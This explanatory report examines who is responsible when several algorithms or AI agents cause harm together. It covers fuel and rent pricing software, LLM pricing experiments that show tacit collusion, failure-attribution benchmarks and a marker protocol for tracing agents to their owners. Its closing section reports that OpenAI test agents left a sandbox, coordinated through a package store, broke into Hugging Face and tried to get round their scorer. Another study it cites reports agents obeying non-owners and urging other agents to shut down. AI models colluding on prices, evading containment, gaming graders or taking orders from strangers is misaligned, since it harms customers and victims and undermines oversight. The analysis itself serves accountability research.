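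A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could also mislead. If stations bought the software because they expected local competition to weaken, their margins would have risen anyway. The economists therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters as an instrument, which is something that affects whether a station adopts but should not otherwise affect its margin. A brand's national decision makes its station in a particular town more likely to adopt, whatever is happening in that town. The method fails if adopting brands made other changes at the same time that raised margins.

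Assad and colleagues reported in the 2021 version of their paper that margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with a competitor nearby. In their 2020 working paper, they looked separately at markets with just two stations, where margins did not change when one station adopted but rose by 28% when both did. On a hypothetical margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would add a little over 2 cents, which few drivers would notice on a single visit.

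This pattern helps to rule out the innocent explanation that the software simply helped stations judge demand better. If it had, stations with no competitors should also have profited, and so should stations whose competitors hadn't adopted the software. The gain seems to have depended on two programs competing with each other. Each program may have matched the other's price cuts so quickly that neither station could win customers by cutting. Experiments with pricing programs, covered in the next section, show how higher prices can emerge without an agreement.

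In a market with two stations, each owner's purchase of the software passes the but-for test, because margins do not rise without it. But buying the software is an ordinary business decision, and each owner could truthfully say that it did not affect margins until the competitor bought it too.

The study is good evidence about what happened in these markets, but it can't be used against any particular vendor. Prices alone do not show whose software a station ran, or whether two neighbours had the same supplier. A shared supplier could help its customers coordinate. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) compares this arrangement to a wheel, with the supplier as the hub and the stations that adopt its software as the spokes. If neighbouring stations used different suppliers, there would be no hub to investigate.

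### RealPage and the common vendor

In a contrasting case, many US landlords set rents with the help of software from one company, RealPage. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage under antitrust law. They alleged that competing landlords gave the company confidential data about their rents and leases, and that its software used this data to recommend rents to all of them. The department later added several large landlords to the case.

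The landlords had contracts with a known company, and the data passed through its systems, so the authorities did not have to infer adoption from prices, as the economists had to in Germany. The alleged wrong was also easier to describe than a harmful interaction between independent programs, because firms can break antitrust law by exchanging confidential information through a go-between, whether or not an algorithm is involved.

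In November 2025 the US Justice Department proposed a settlement, subject to a judge's approval. RealPage would stop using competing landlords' confidential data when recommending rents, though it could still train its models on that data once it was at least a year old. A monitor would check that it complied. RealPage would pay no fine and admit no wrongdoing, and the settlement would not establish that it had broken the law.

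A New York law, in force since December 2025, restricts landlords' use of software that coordinates rents among them. RealPage sued to block it, arguing that it violates freedom of speech. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to all industries. It prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing anyone into adopting the price such an algorithm recommends. Neither law seems to cover two competitors that independently buy different programs, a case in which it is harder to hold anyone responsible.

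### The cases in which someone was held to account

| Case | Length of the harm | Main records | Time to findings | Who was held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares and futures, 2010 | under an hour | exchange data, accounts, interviews | 147 days | nobody in the official report; Sarao later convicted of spoofing |
| US Treasuries, 2014 | 12 minutes | orders and trades matched to firms | 271 days | nobody |
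| European shares, 2022 | minutes | Citigroup's own systems | two years to the fines | Citigroup, for poor controls |
| Iberian grid, 2025 | collapse in seconds, repairs in hours | data from plants and grid operators | 326 days | nobody for the blackout itself; penalty cases for rule breaches |
| German fuel, from 2017 | years | stations' reported prices | about three years | nobody |
| US rents, RealPage | years | contracts and shared data | lawsuit in 2024 | RealPage sued; proposed settlement without admission |

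Whether a case had a culprit did not depend on how quickly the harm happened. Citigroup's mistake and the Treasury swing lasted only minutes, while the German and American pricing software affected customers over years. Detailed records do not guarantee that investigators will find a culprit, either. The Treasury investigators could match orders to firms within a millisecond and still had nobody to accuse, whereas the trader at Citigroup needed only to look at one screen.

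In both the Citigroup and RealPage cases, one organisation played an important part, and the authorities could rely on a rule that did not require them to explain the whole outcome. UK regulators could penalise Citigroup for bad controls without working out how other traders had reacted. US antitrust authorities could challenge the data sharing in the RealPage case without proving how much of any tenant's rent was due to the software. Spain has plenty of rules to enforce, but no single organisation was central to the failure there, so it may issue many fines without any agreement on who was to blame.

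These six cases can't show how often such failures have a culprit, because investigators write long reports about puzzling events and may study a case much less when a firm quickly admits a typing error. Slow harms are even easier to miss. Economists could study German fuel prices because the law already required stations to report them, but comparable price increases elsewhere may have left no public record.

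## Experiments in which acceptable agents produce a bad result together

A researcher who builds a market out of programs can remove or replace one program and run the market again, whereas nobody could rerun the flash crash of 6 May 2010 without the big seller. The researcher can also test each program alone beforehand, to see whether the group causes harm that nobody would have predicted from those tests. Few experiments include both steps, and in some of the best-known ones a person or a defective agent was at fault.

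### Two safe models and a misuser

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied what a malicious person can get from two language models that testers would judge safe separately. One task was to produce code with a security vulnerability, which succeeded in fewer than 3% of cases with either model alone and in 43% with both.

Both models would have passed a test of how often each produced vulnerable code by itself, and removing either one brings the rate back below 3%. But a person with a harmful aim chose the models and combined their work, so the study is better evidence about the limits of testing models one at a time than about harm that nobody intended.

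### Agents with owners, e-mail and a chat server

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, observed agents in a much less controlled setting. They gave each agent its own virtual computer, an e-mail account and access to the chat service Discord, and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break the agents over two weeks. Four agents on one Discord server ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and two on another server ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

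One researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The agents also designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested, and Flux set up a recurring job to check for new messages indefinitely. Neither agent could have kept the exchange going alone, but the researcher had in effect instructed them to loop. The token use was also small, since four agents write about 70,000 tokens in a single run of one of the pricing experiments described below.

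Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the server and store a link to it in memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added "holidays" with special rules. Ash followed them and tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also sent the link, without being asked, to Jarvis, an agent with a different, fictional owner. This is the closest the study comes to agents with different owners triggering bad behavior in one another. Ash would have failed if tested alone, because it took orders from someone who was not its owner.

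Contact between agents sometimes helped. Doug warned Mira that a researcher was making the same suspicious request to both of them, and Mira agreed to stop complying. In another test, a researcher e-mailed the two agents, claiming to be their real owner and to have lost his accounts to an impostor. They rightly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the Discord account he said had been stolen, and each agent's agreement reinforced the other's. Both would have rejected the claim even if it had been true.

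Shapira and colleagues argue that responsibility becomes harder to trace when one agent's action triggers another's. Their cases give this only limited support. People started most of the agents' actions, and each server ran on a single developer's model. Doug and Mira shared an owner, and Ash and Flux apparently did too. The study had no comparison group because the researchers wanted to show that such failures were possible, not estimate how often they occur.

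### Overfishing a shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a limited resource. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month, every agent chooses how much to catch, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls too low, fishing ends for everyone.

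The five agents can take a total of 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, which is 10 tonnes each. If each takes 12 instead, the stock recovers to only 80 tonnes after the first month and 40 after the second, so in the third month there are not enough fish for everyone. If one agent had kept to 10 tonnes, there would still have been too few fish in the third month, so by the but-for test its extra two tonnes made no difference. But if that agent had not fished at all, the other four would have taken only 48 tonnes a month, which the stock could sustain. Whether an agent caused the collapse therefore depends on what an investigator thinks it should have done instead.

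Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models. All but the most powerful failed to sustain the shared resource, and even the best succeeded in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did worse when they could not communicate. The researchers also tested the models separately on skills such as working out a sustainable catch, and those with low scores tended to fail in the group as well. The simulation does produce harm, but a tester could often have predicted it by testing a single agent alone. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the success rates are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

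### A group bias that no member shows alone

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), studied how a group of agents settles on an arbitrary name. Agents met in pairs, each chose a name from the same list, and they did better if their choices matched. Each agent remembered its own recent encounters. The researchers compared the group's eventual choice with what agents chose in their first encounter, before they had any memories. Groups could be biased towards particular names even when their agents showed no preference at first.

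An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent without memories chooses A or B equally often, but chooses A 55% of the time once it has had some success with both. Testing only first choices would miss this preference, because it appears only after the agent has interacted with others. Over many encounters, this small preference can lead the agents to usually settle on A. The researchers likewise traced the bias to the different memories that agents form by communicating. It persisted when they changed the prompt and the names.

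This experiment is good evidence that a group can have a property that ordinary tests of its members would miss. No agent was faulty, but preferring one arbitrary name to another harms nobody. The result would be more worrying if the convention hurt people, as a shared habit of ranking some job applicants lower would. A more thorough tester might also find the preference without running a group, by giving a single agent an invented history.

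### Pricing programs that learn by trial and error

Harm is easier to measure in a simulated market because economists can calculate both the competitive price and the monopoly price. In the best-known early experiment, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), Q-learning programs set prices against one another in 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions.

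A Q-learning program keeps a table of scores, one for each price it could charge in each situation. A situation here consists of the prices that all the sellers charged recently. The score estimates how much profit will follow from charging that price. After every period the program revises one score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to later profit. Suppose α is 0.1 and δ is 0.95. If the old score is 10, the profit is 1 and the best score in the next situation is 12, the new score is 9 + 0.1 × 12.4, or 10.24. The program usually charges the price with the highest score, but sometimes it tries one at random to update that price's score.

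Although nobody told the programs to collude and they could not communicate, they learned to charge prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level. If one program undercut the other, prices stayed low for a period, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Calvano and colleagues treat this punishment as the evidence of collusion, because a high price alone might only mean that the programs had failed to learn the best strategy. The effect weakened with more sellers but was still substantial with three or four.

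A test of one program would probably have found nothing wrong. Under certain conditions, Q-learning finds the most profitable strategy in an environment that doesn't change, which is what a seller would want. The experiment therefore shows that, at least in a simulation, programs can harm customers together even when none of them is faulty individually.

However, the programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. If sellers changed their prices once an hour, 300,000 periods would take 34 years. Prices began to rise much earlier, though. The result also depends on the type of program. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven other learning algorithms in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. Of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, 20 had reached competitive prices after 10 million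 periods.

### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced the Q-learning programs with language models. Lee (2026) reused much of their design in *Who Leads and Who Collects* and describes the set-up. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each had an instruction to maximise long-run profit, a record of recent periods and short notes it had written to itself. Prices soon rose above the competitive level, although the agents could not communicate and the instructions did not mention coordination. In their notes, the agents often expressed concern about price wars.

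According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and her co-authors asked whether high prices could arise without anyone instructing or intending the agents to collude. Their results suggest they can, though small and apparently innocent changes to the prompt's wording affected how high prices went. One could object that telling agents to maximise long-run profit invites collusion, but long-run profit is an ordinary goal for a company.

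Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, provide the most useful comparisons, because they tested agents alone and then replaced them one at a time. Their agents ran on versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model whose trained weights are public. The researchers first tested whether the agents could find a monopolist's best price and the competitive price in a single round, and the agents came within 5% of both. The researchers then varied how far ahead they instructed each agent to look, along with other features of the market.

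| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
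| Five patient agents | 3% |

Replacing one of the two patient agents with a short-sighted one removes more than half of the price increase, and replacing both removes nearly all of it. Each patient agent therefore contributes to the increase, even though it passed the test on its own. Of these experiments, this one most clearly shows harm without an individually faulty agent. It also fits the German fuel data, in which margins in two-station markets rose only after both stations adopted pricing software.

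The table also shows that differences between the sellers weakened the effect in most cases, and that it almost disappeared with five sellers. The percentages for different numbers of sellers are not fully comparable, because the competitive price falls as more firms enter. In Lee's version of the market, a monopoly price would be about 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 54% above it with four. An 11% increase with four sellers is therefore a smaller share of the possible increase than it would be with two.

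A company might be at fault for not telling its agent to avoid collusion, but the evidence on whether such instructions help is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that agents running on GPT-5-mini responded to them. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used markets in which firms choose how much to produce. According to Lee's summary, a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion in these markets, but an outside enforcement mechanism did.

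### The same model in a different harness

Bichler and colleagues found that the software around a model can matter as much as the model. In one set-up, the model received the raw history of the market, including its rival's prices, and chose a new price every period. Two such agents kept prices above the competitive level, even in a market where undercutting by a tiny amount wins every customer. In the other set-up, the model received a summary of its own past profits. Every 25 periods it assigned a probability to each possible price, and a simple program then used those probabilities to draw prices at random. Two of these agents moved their prices towards the competitive level.

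The second method is also cheaper, since the seller doesn't need to run a language model for every price. A company that chose it to save money could avoid collusion without meaning to, while its competitor chose the first method because it seemed more responsive. When the researchers combined similar designs in one market, one agent sometimes held a high price while the other learned to charge slightly less. The first agent then occasionally cut its price to win back sales. Both agents could keep their prices above cost this way, although the prices never settled.

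These results make it harder to say which agent was acceptable. A developer could test its model thoroughly and still not know what prices the model will set, because another company may write the harness. Bichler and colleagues conclude that anyone auditing pricing agents has to examine how companies deploy them, as well as the models and prompts. They avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

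### Four developers in one market

Most of these experiments used copies of one model or related models from a single developer. Lee instead tested markets with four sellers, using small, inexpensive models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Some markets used four copies of one model, some used two copies each of two models, and one combination used all four models. Lee ran each combination 20 times, with 200 periods per run.

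The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Each firm earned 0.20 per period at the monopoly price, compared with 0.08 under competition. A firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn 0.34 for that period and reduce each rival's profit to 0.08. High prices are therefore hard to sustain unless sellers forgo this immediate gain.

Lee measured collusion with an index that is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. An average profit of 0.14, for example, gives a score of about 0.5. A low score does not always mean customers are paying low prices, because profit also falls when firms charge so much that customers stop buying.

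| Models running the four firms | Mean index | Mean price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
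| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The market with two Gemini and two Claude firms came closest to a monopoly, and customers were about as badly off as they would have been under one. It is hard to say which developer's model was responsible. If the Claude firms are replaced with Gemini or DeepSeek firms, the index stays above 0.7, so the Claude firms were not needed for high prices. If the Gemini firms are replaced instead, the index is 0.79 with Claude firms in their place but only 0.33 with DeepSeek firms. The result of the but-for test for Gemini therefore depends on which model replaces it, and an investigator could not determine the right replacement even with unlimited reruns.

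In the market with Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini firms kept prices high, charging 1.85 on average, while the DeepSeek firms charged 1.79. This small difference gave the DeepSeek firms considerably more profit, and the Gemini firms usually did not cut their own prices in response. Lee points out that the firm that led prices up gained the least among the models that colluded. A regulator who looked for the leader by investigating the most profitable firm would therefore find a follower.

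It is less certain that every agent here was individually acceptable. Gemini firms always started at 3.00, far above the monopoly price, and in four of the 20 all-Gemini runs they stayed there, earning less than half the competitive profit. A tester could have noticed the opening price before putting the model in a market. Agents running on Gemini and Claude also mentioned collusion in more than a fifth of their notes, which a company could have read. The notes are weak evidence of why the agents chose a price, though, because a model's stated reasons need not match how it produced its answer. The problem with GPT firms was clearer, because their prices never settled even when they competed only with copies of themselves. A test using GPT alone could therefore have revealed the instability they brought to mixed markets.

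The evidence that mixing developers changes the result is also weaker than the averages suggest. Under Lee's main test, none of the differences between a mixed market and the average of its single-model markets remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For the market with Gemini and GPT, the difference changed direction between two days of data collection. Lee used only one prompt, one type of market and small models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and expects the ranking of the models to change. *Institutional AI* does provide some support from another type of market, where Lee reports that pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

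When four firms each used a model from a different developer, half of Lee's 20 runs ended near the competitive outcome, and customers were almost as well off as under competition. Three runs still ended near monopoly profit, although the models did not communicate with each other.

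## Tests of tracing an outcome back to an agent and its owner

In the pricing experiments, the researchers knew which model set each firm's prices and could read the notes it wrote. Investigators of a real incident usually start with less information. If one organisation ran all the agents, it may have a complete log and only need to find the agent that went wrong. If the agent belonged to a stranger, the victim first has to find out who ran it. Researchers have tested methods for each of these tasks separately.

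### Finding the agent that went wrong

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built Who&When, a benchmark, or set of test cases with known answers. They gave teams of language-model agents real-world questions from two existing test sets and kept the logs of teams that failed. One team, Magentic-One, had five specialised agents, including one that browsed the web and one that read local files. A program had assembled each of the other 126 teams for a particular question. The benchmark contains 184 logs, the longest with 130 steps.

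Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named the agent mainly responsible, the step where it went wrong and the reason. They marked 15–30% of their labels as uncertain, discussed these until they all agreed, then checked one another's work. The three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on this, an average of about 27 minutes per log.

The experts looked for the "decisive error", a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The steps before the mistake stay the same, and later steps change to fit the correction. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

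This is a but-for test, but a lenient one, because it assumes that everything after the corrected step goes right. Suppose one agent copies the wrong figure from a table, and a second agent later makes an unrelated arithmetic error. Correcting the first mistake alone would not have saved the answer, yet under the definition only the first agent is responsible. This helps a programmer decide where to start repairs, but it is a poor basis for dividing blame.

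Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the decisive errors. Given the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases, compared with about 21% for random guessing. It was best at finding the right step when it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, but it succeeded in only 14.2% of cases, compared with about 12% for random guessing. Accuracy fell as logs grew longer and was close to zero for logs with more than 90 steps.

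A model can also name the right agent partly by luck. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o often blamed the right agent for the wrong step. It named the right agent in about 60% of the Magentic-One logs but the right step in only 7%.

The methods were more useful for finding patterns. All three that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified which Magentic-One agent made decisive errors most often across all the logs. This would help a company whose product fails often, but it would not help an investigator explain a single incident.

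### Better results in 2026

The best results have improved considerably since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which steps used information from earlier ones. It then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects before choosing a culprit. In one log, an agent retrieved a ranking of films correctly, but a second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in the top ten, so the team reported five films instead of six. The method attributed the error to the second agent, as the human experts had.

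With the best of three models, this method found the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When logs and the right step in 52.7%. The seven other methods that Deng and colleagues tested found the right step in at most 43.5%. The same model found it in only 17.9% when given the whole log at once, so most of the gain came from the method rather than from a newer model. These figures were reported by the method's developers.

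*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) argues that knowing where an agent got its information is not enough, because the agent may have faithfully repeated a mistake in its source or misread a correct one. Its method therefore checks selected handoffs to see whether the receiving agent used its source properly. On 1,228 failed runs from five sets of logs, the method found the decisive step 2.2–11.1 percentage points more often than a single reading of the whole log did. A map of which agents used whose information gave mixed results by itself, but adding the checks improved accuracy in all four sets where the researchers tested them separately.

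### Planted errors are easier to find

Scores are higher on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's developers took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept those that then failed. The label for the faulty agent and step is more certain than an expert's opinion, because the run had succeeded without the error. On a sample of these runs, Deng and colleagues' method found the right agent in 85.4% of cases and the right step in 80.3%.

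But these errors are much easier to find. The model that found 17.9% of the decisive steps in Who&When from a single reading found 69.7% in the newer benchmark. Xu and Gao (2026) identified a possible reason in *Auditing Failure Attribution*. They trained a simple classifier on the words in each step, without letting it compare steps. In two of the benchmark's agent systems, it found 95–100% of the planted errors. The planted errors must have left recognisable traces in the wording, because the classifier had no way to notice that an agent contradicted earlier evidence.

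In one of those systems, the agents' written reasoning also stopped after the planted error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31–99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. Deng and colleagues' method prompts existing models, so it may not have relied on where the reasoning stopped.

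Xu and Gao also examined AFTraj, a benchmark with both planted and natural errors. A similar classifier found 66% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones. Real accidents involve natural errors, so the 52.7% on Who&When is a better guide than the 80.3% to what an investigator could expect.

### A benchmark that always has a culprit

Who&When and Who&When Pro contain no log where the correct answer is that no agent made a mistake. A method can therefore score highly on both even if it cannot recognise such a case. *CoLFA* (2026), one of the newest methods, still defines the task as finding one decisive step and one responsible agent.

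Researchers sometimes exclude failures that the agent's behaviour did not cause. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) dropped 12 of the 100 failed runs in its test set for this reason. This is reasonable for testing a debugging tool, but an accident investigator has to explain such failures too.

*DCFA* (2026) considers failures with several causes. If no single correction would have made the run succeed, the paper defines the decisive error as the one whose correction would have helped most. In the example of the five equal sellers, correcting any one seller would help as much as correcting any other, so a method that must name one agent would have to choose arbitrarily.

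*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) tested whether experts agree on which steps contributed to a failure. Three experts independently read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and 56.1% were marked by only one expert. Experts can disagree because they have different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. For example, one may expect a web search first, while another accepts an agent that starts by writing code. In the fishing simulation, whether an agent had caused the collapse likewise depended on what it should have done instead.

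*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found much more agreement among annotators who looked for the critical error in 486 failed runs. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.91 on one set of tasks and 0.67 on a set of longer programming tasks. Their question was narrower than the one given to the experts in the other study, who could mark as many steps as they liked. People may agree on the most important mistake while disagreeing about which others mattered. If the instructions ask for one critical error, agreement also does not prove that there was only one.

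The Aegis benchmark tests whether a model can identify the faulty agents in a conversation, of which there may be several. Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 identified exactly the right set in 20.7% of conversations. On a measure that gives partial credit, it scored 50.0%, compared with 49.2% for blaming every agent.

Sometimes the fault lies outside the agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a defect that enters through shared data or an out-of-date permission. Engineers who blamed the last agent to touch the work would then repair a part that had behaved correctly. Reid and colleagues note that some outcomes have no single point of failure.

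The benchmark logs are also unusually easy to analyse, because each is a complete record of a task with a known right answer, and in Who&When only one agent acts at a time. Trading programs, by contrast, act simultaneously, and each firm holds only its own records. Reid and colleagues warn that even within one organisation, the information needed to reconstruct an event may be scattered across several agents.

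### What the victim sees and what the vendor sees

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a stranger's agent causes harm, the evidence needed to trace the agent to its owner is split between the victim and the model's vendor. The victim sees the agent's messages or network traffic, but not which model the agent uses or who pays for it. The vendor, which hosts the model and sells access to it, has logs that link each request to a customer's account. But it sees only the text that goes into and comes out of its model, not what the agent then does elsewhere.

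Suppose a retailer's website slows down because a badly configured agent keeps checking its prices. The retailer sees thousands of requests, while the model's vendor sees a customer asking a model to interpret some prices. Neither company alone can link the requests to the customer's account. For the same reason, the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were not identified until Hugging Face and OpenAI combined their investigations.

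### Tracing an agent with a marker

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the two sets of evidence. Its simplest form assumes that the deployer is not trying to hide.

1. The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body puts a distinctive marker in something the agent will read. It could be an unusual product name on a web page or a reference code such as RMA-7T4Q19 in a message. If the agent does not accept messages, the investigators must predict where it will go next and leave the marker there.
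3. They record when the agent reads the marker, then send the marker and a narrow time window to each participating vendor. They have to ask every vendor because they don't know whose model the agent uses.
4. Each vendor searches the text that its models received during that window. If it finds the marker, it can identify the session and the customer's account.
5. The vendor can warn the customer or suspend the account. It can also give the result to the authorities for further investigation.

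Only the vendor searches the logs, so investigators don't see other customers' conversations. Agents also don't need to carry an identifier in advance.

In the researchers' tests, the vendor's search recovered every reference code placed in a conversation and every random code placed in a server's response, provided the code reached the model. This is unsurprising, since the search only has to match an exact string of characters. It is less certain that a code will reach the model, because some agents use a second language model to extract the useful text from web pages before the main model reads them. The codes that survived this step best still got through more than 60% of the time.

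A telephone agent may mishear a code, and an agent that summarises long conversations may leave it out. For such cases, the researchers used meaning-based markers, which are combinations of properties such as the caller's mood, the topic and the style of a page. Because a single property would match far too many sessions, the investigators choose several at random, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain most of them.

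With five properties, the vendor's search behaved as follows.

| Type of material | Properties needed for a match | Marked sessions or pages found | Unmarked ones wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The false matches matter because a large vendor handles many sessions at once. If 10,000 unrelated conversations were active during the time window, a rate of 1.5% would produce 150 false matches, with the right account mixed in with them. Requiring six of nine properties to match reduced the rate to 0.2%, or 20 false matches in this example, but the search then missed about a fifth of the marked conversations. The researchers therefore treat the matches as a ranked list of candidates for people to review.

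Chocron and colleagues used computer-generated conversations, archived web pages and 15 specially built hacking exercises, not a vendor's real logs. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to recognise. The laboratory figures are promising, but they don't show how well the search would work among a vendor's real customers.

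### Agents that the marker cannot trace

The protocol works only if a vendor hosts the model. If someone downloads a model with publicly available weights and runs it on their own computers, no vendor has logs to search. For the same reason, the protocol cannot trace programs without a language model, such as the booksellers' pricing rules.

Timing is another obstacle, because investigators must usually place the marker while the agent is still active, and the main events of the flash crash were over in under an hour. The researchers also let any sufficiently long and unusual text that an agent reads serve as a marker. A victim that had kept a copy of what it sent might therefore trace the agent afterwards, if the vendor still had its logs. This would be harder in a market where the agents read only prices, because every participant receives the same prices.

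A successful search identifies an account, which may not lead directly to the developer. Some vendors host models that other companies built, and the account holder may be a firm that runs agents for its own customers. Investigators would then need records from each company to find out who built the model, who wrote the harness and who gave the agent its task.

### A list of participants

If both kinds of tracing worked perfectly for the five sellers, the vendors would identify five accounts, and each company's log would show that its agent had followed instructions correctly. The investigators would know who had taken part, but they would still have to choose a test of causation. Officials likewise identified the big seller early in the 2010 inquiry without settling how much it had contributed to the crash.

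Investigators still need the list of participants to know whose records to request. With those records, they could try to estimate each agent's contribution, as Tang and colleagues did for simulated markets. To rerun a real incident, they would also need working copies of every agent and a realistic simulation of its surroundings, neither of which a vendor's logs contain.

An incomplete list of agents can be misleading, as small samples of Bluesky users were in *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems*. Investigators who can trace only agents on hosted models could similarly overstate those agents' contribution because the calculation omits the others.

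## Incidents with deployed AI agents in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had detailed logs of the agents but learned that they were responsible only after comparing evidence with Hugging Face. There was then no dispute about which developer was involved, because OpenAI had built the models and was running all the agents. Two other incidents from 2026, which outside researchers uncovered, also involved only one developer each.

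### How the attack on Hugging Face began

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and had put the agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents could still reach an internal store of software packages, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another there.

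Many of these agents had impossible tasks because the makers of the test had by mistake included flaws that nobody could exploit. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, traced the main message board to one such agent, which asked for help on 8 July. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the nonprofit Redwood Research.

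The agents gained high-level access to several of Hugging Face's systems by using login credentials that people had left exposed online and exploiting flaws in the company's software. They downloaded four private code repositories. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, with fewer safeguards than customers get.

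Accounts differ on why hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were searching the company's datasets for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who later had access to more than a thousand transcripts, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had worked out valid answers to their tasks within a few hours, but they expected the scorer to reject any answer not found in the intended way, and they wanted to get around that check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never added one.

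The agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked their own tasks to run experiments that gathered information for the others. One agent handed out about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with that agent.

Under the but-for test, most of the 700 agents would probably still not count individually as causes. Agents in separate test runs repeated one another's methods, so removing any one of them would rarely have changed the outcome. This is the same overdetermination as with the five sellers, but OpenAI ran all 700 agents and is a but-for cause, because the attack would not have happened without its test.

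### How two investigations found the same agents

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it recognised the pattern of an AI agent but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

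On 19 July an alert notified OpenAI of unusual activity in its research systems, but nothing yet connected this with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them in its response to the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, ten days after the attack began.

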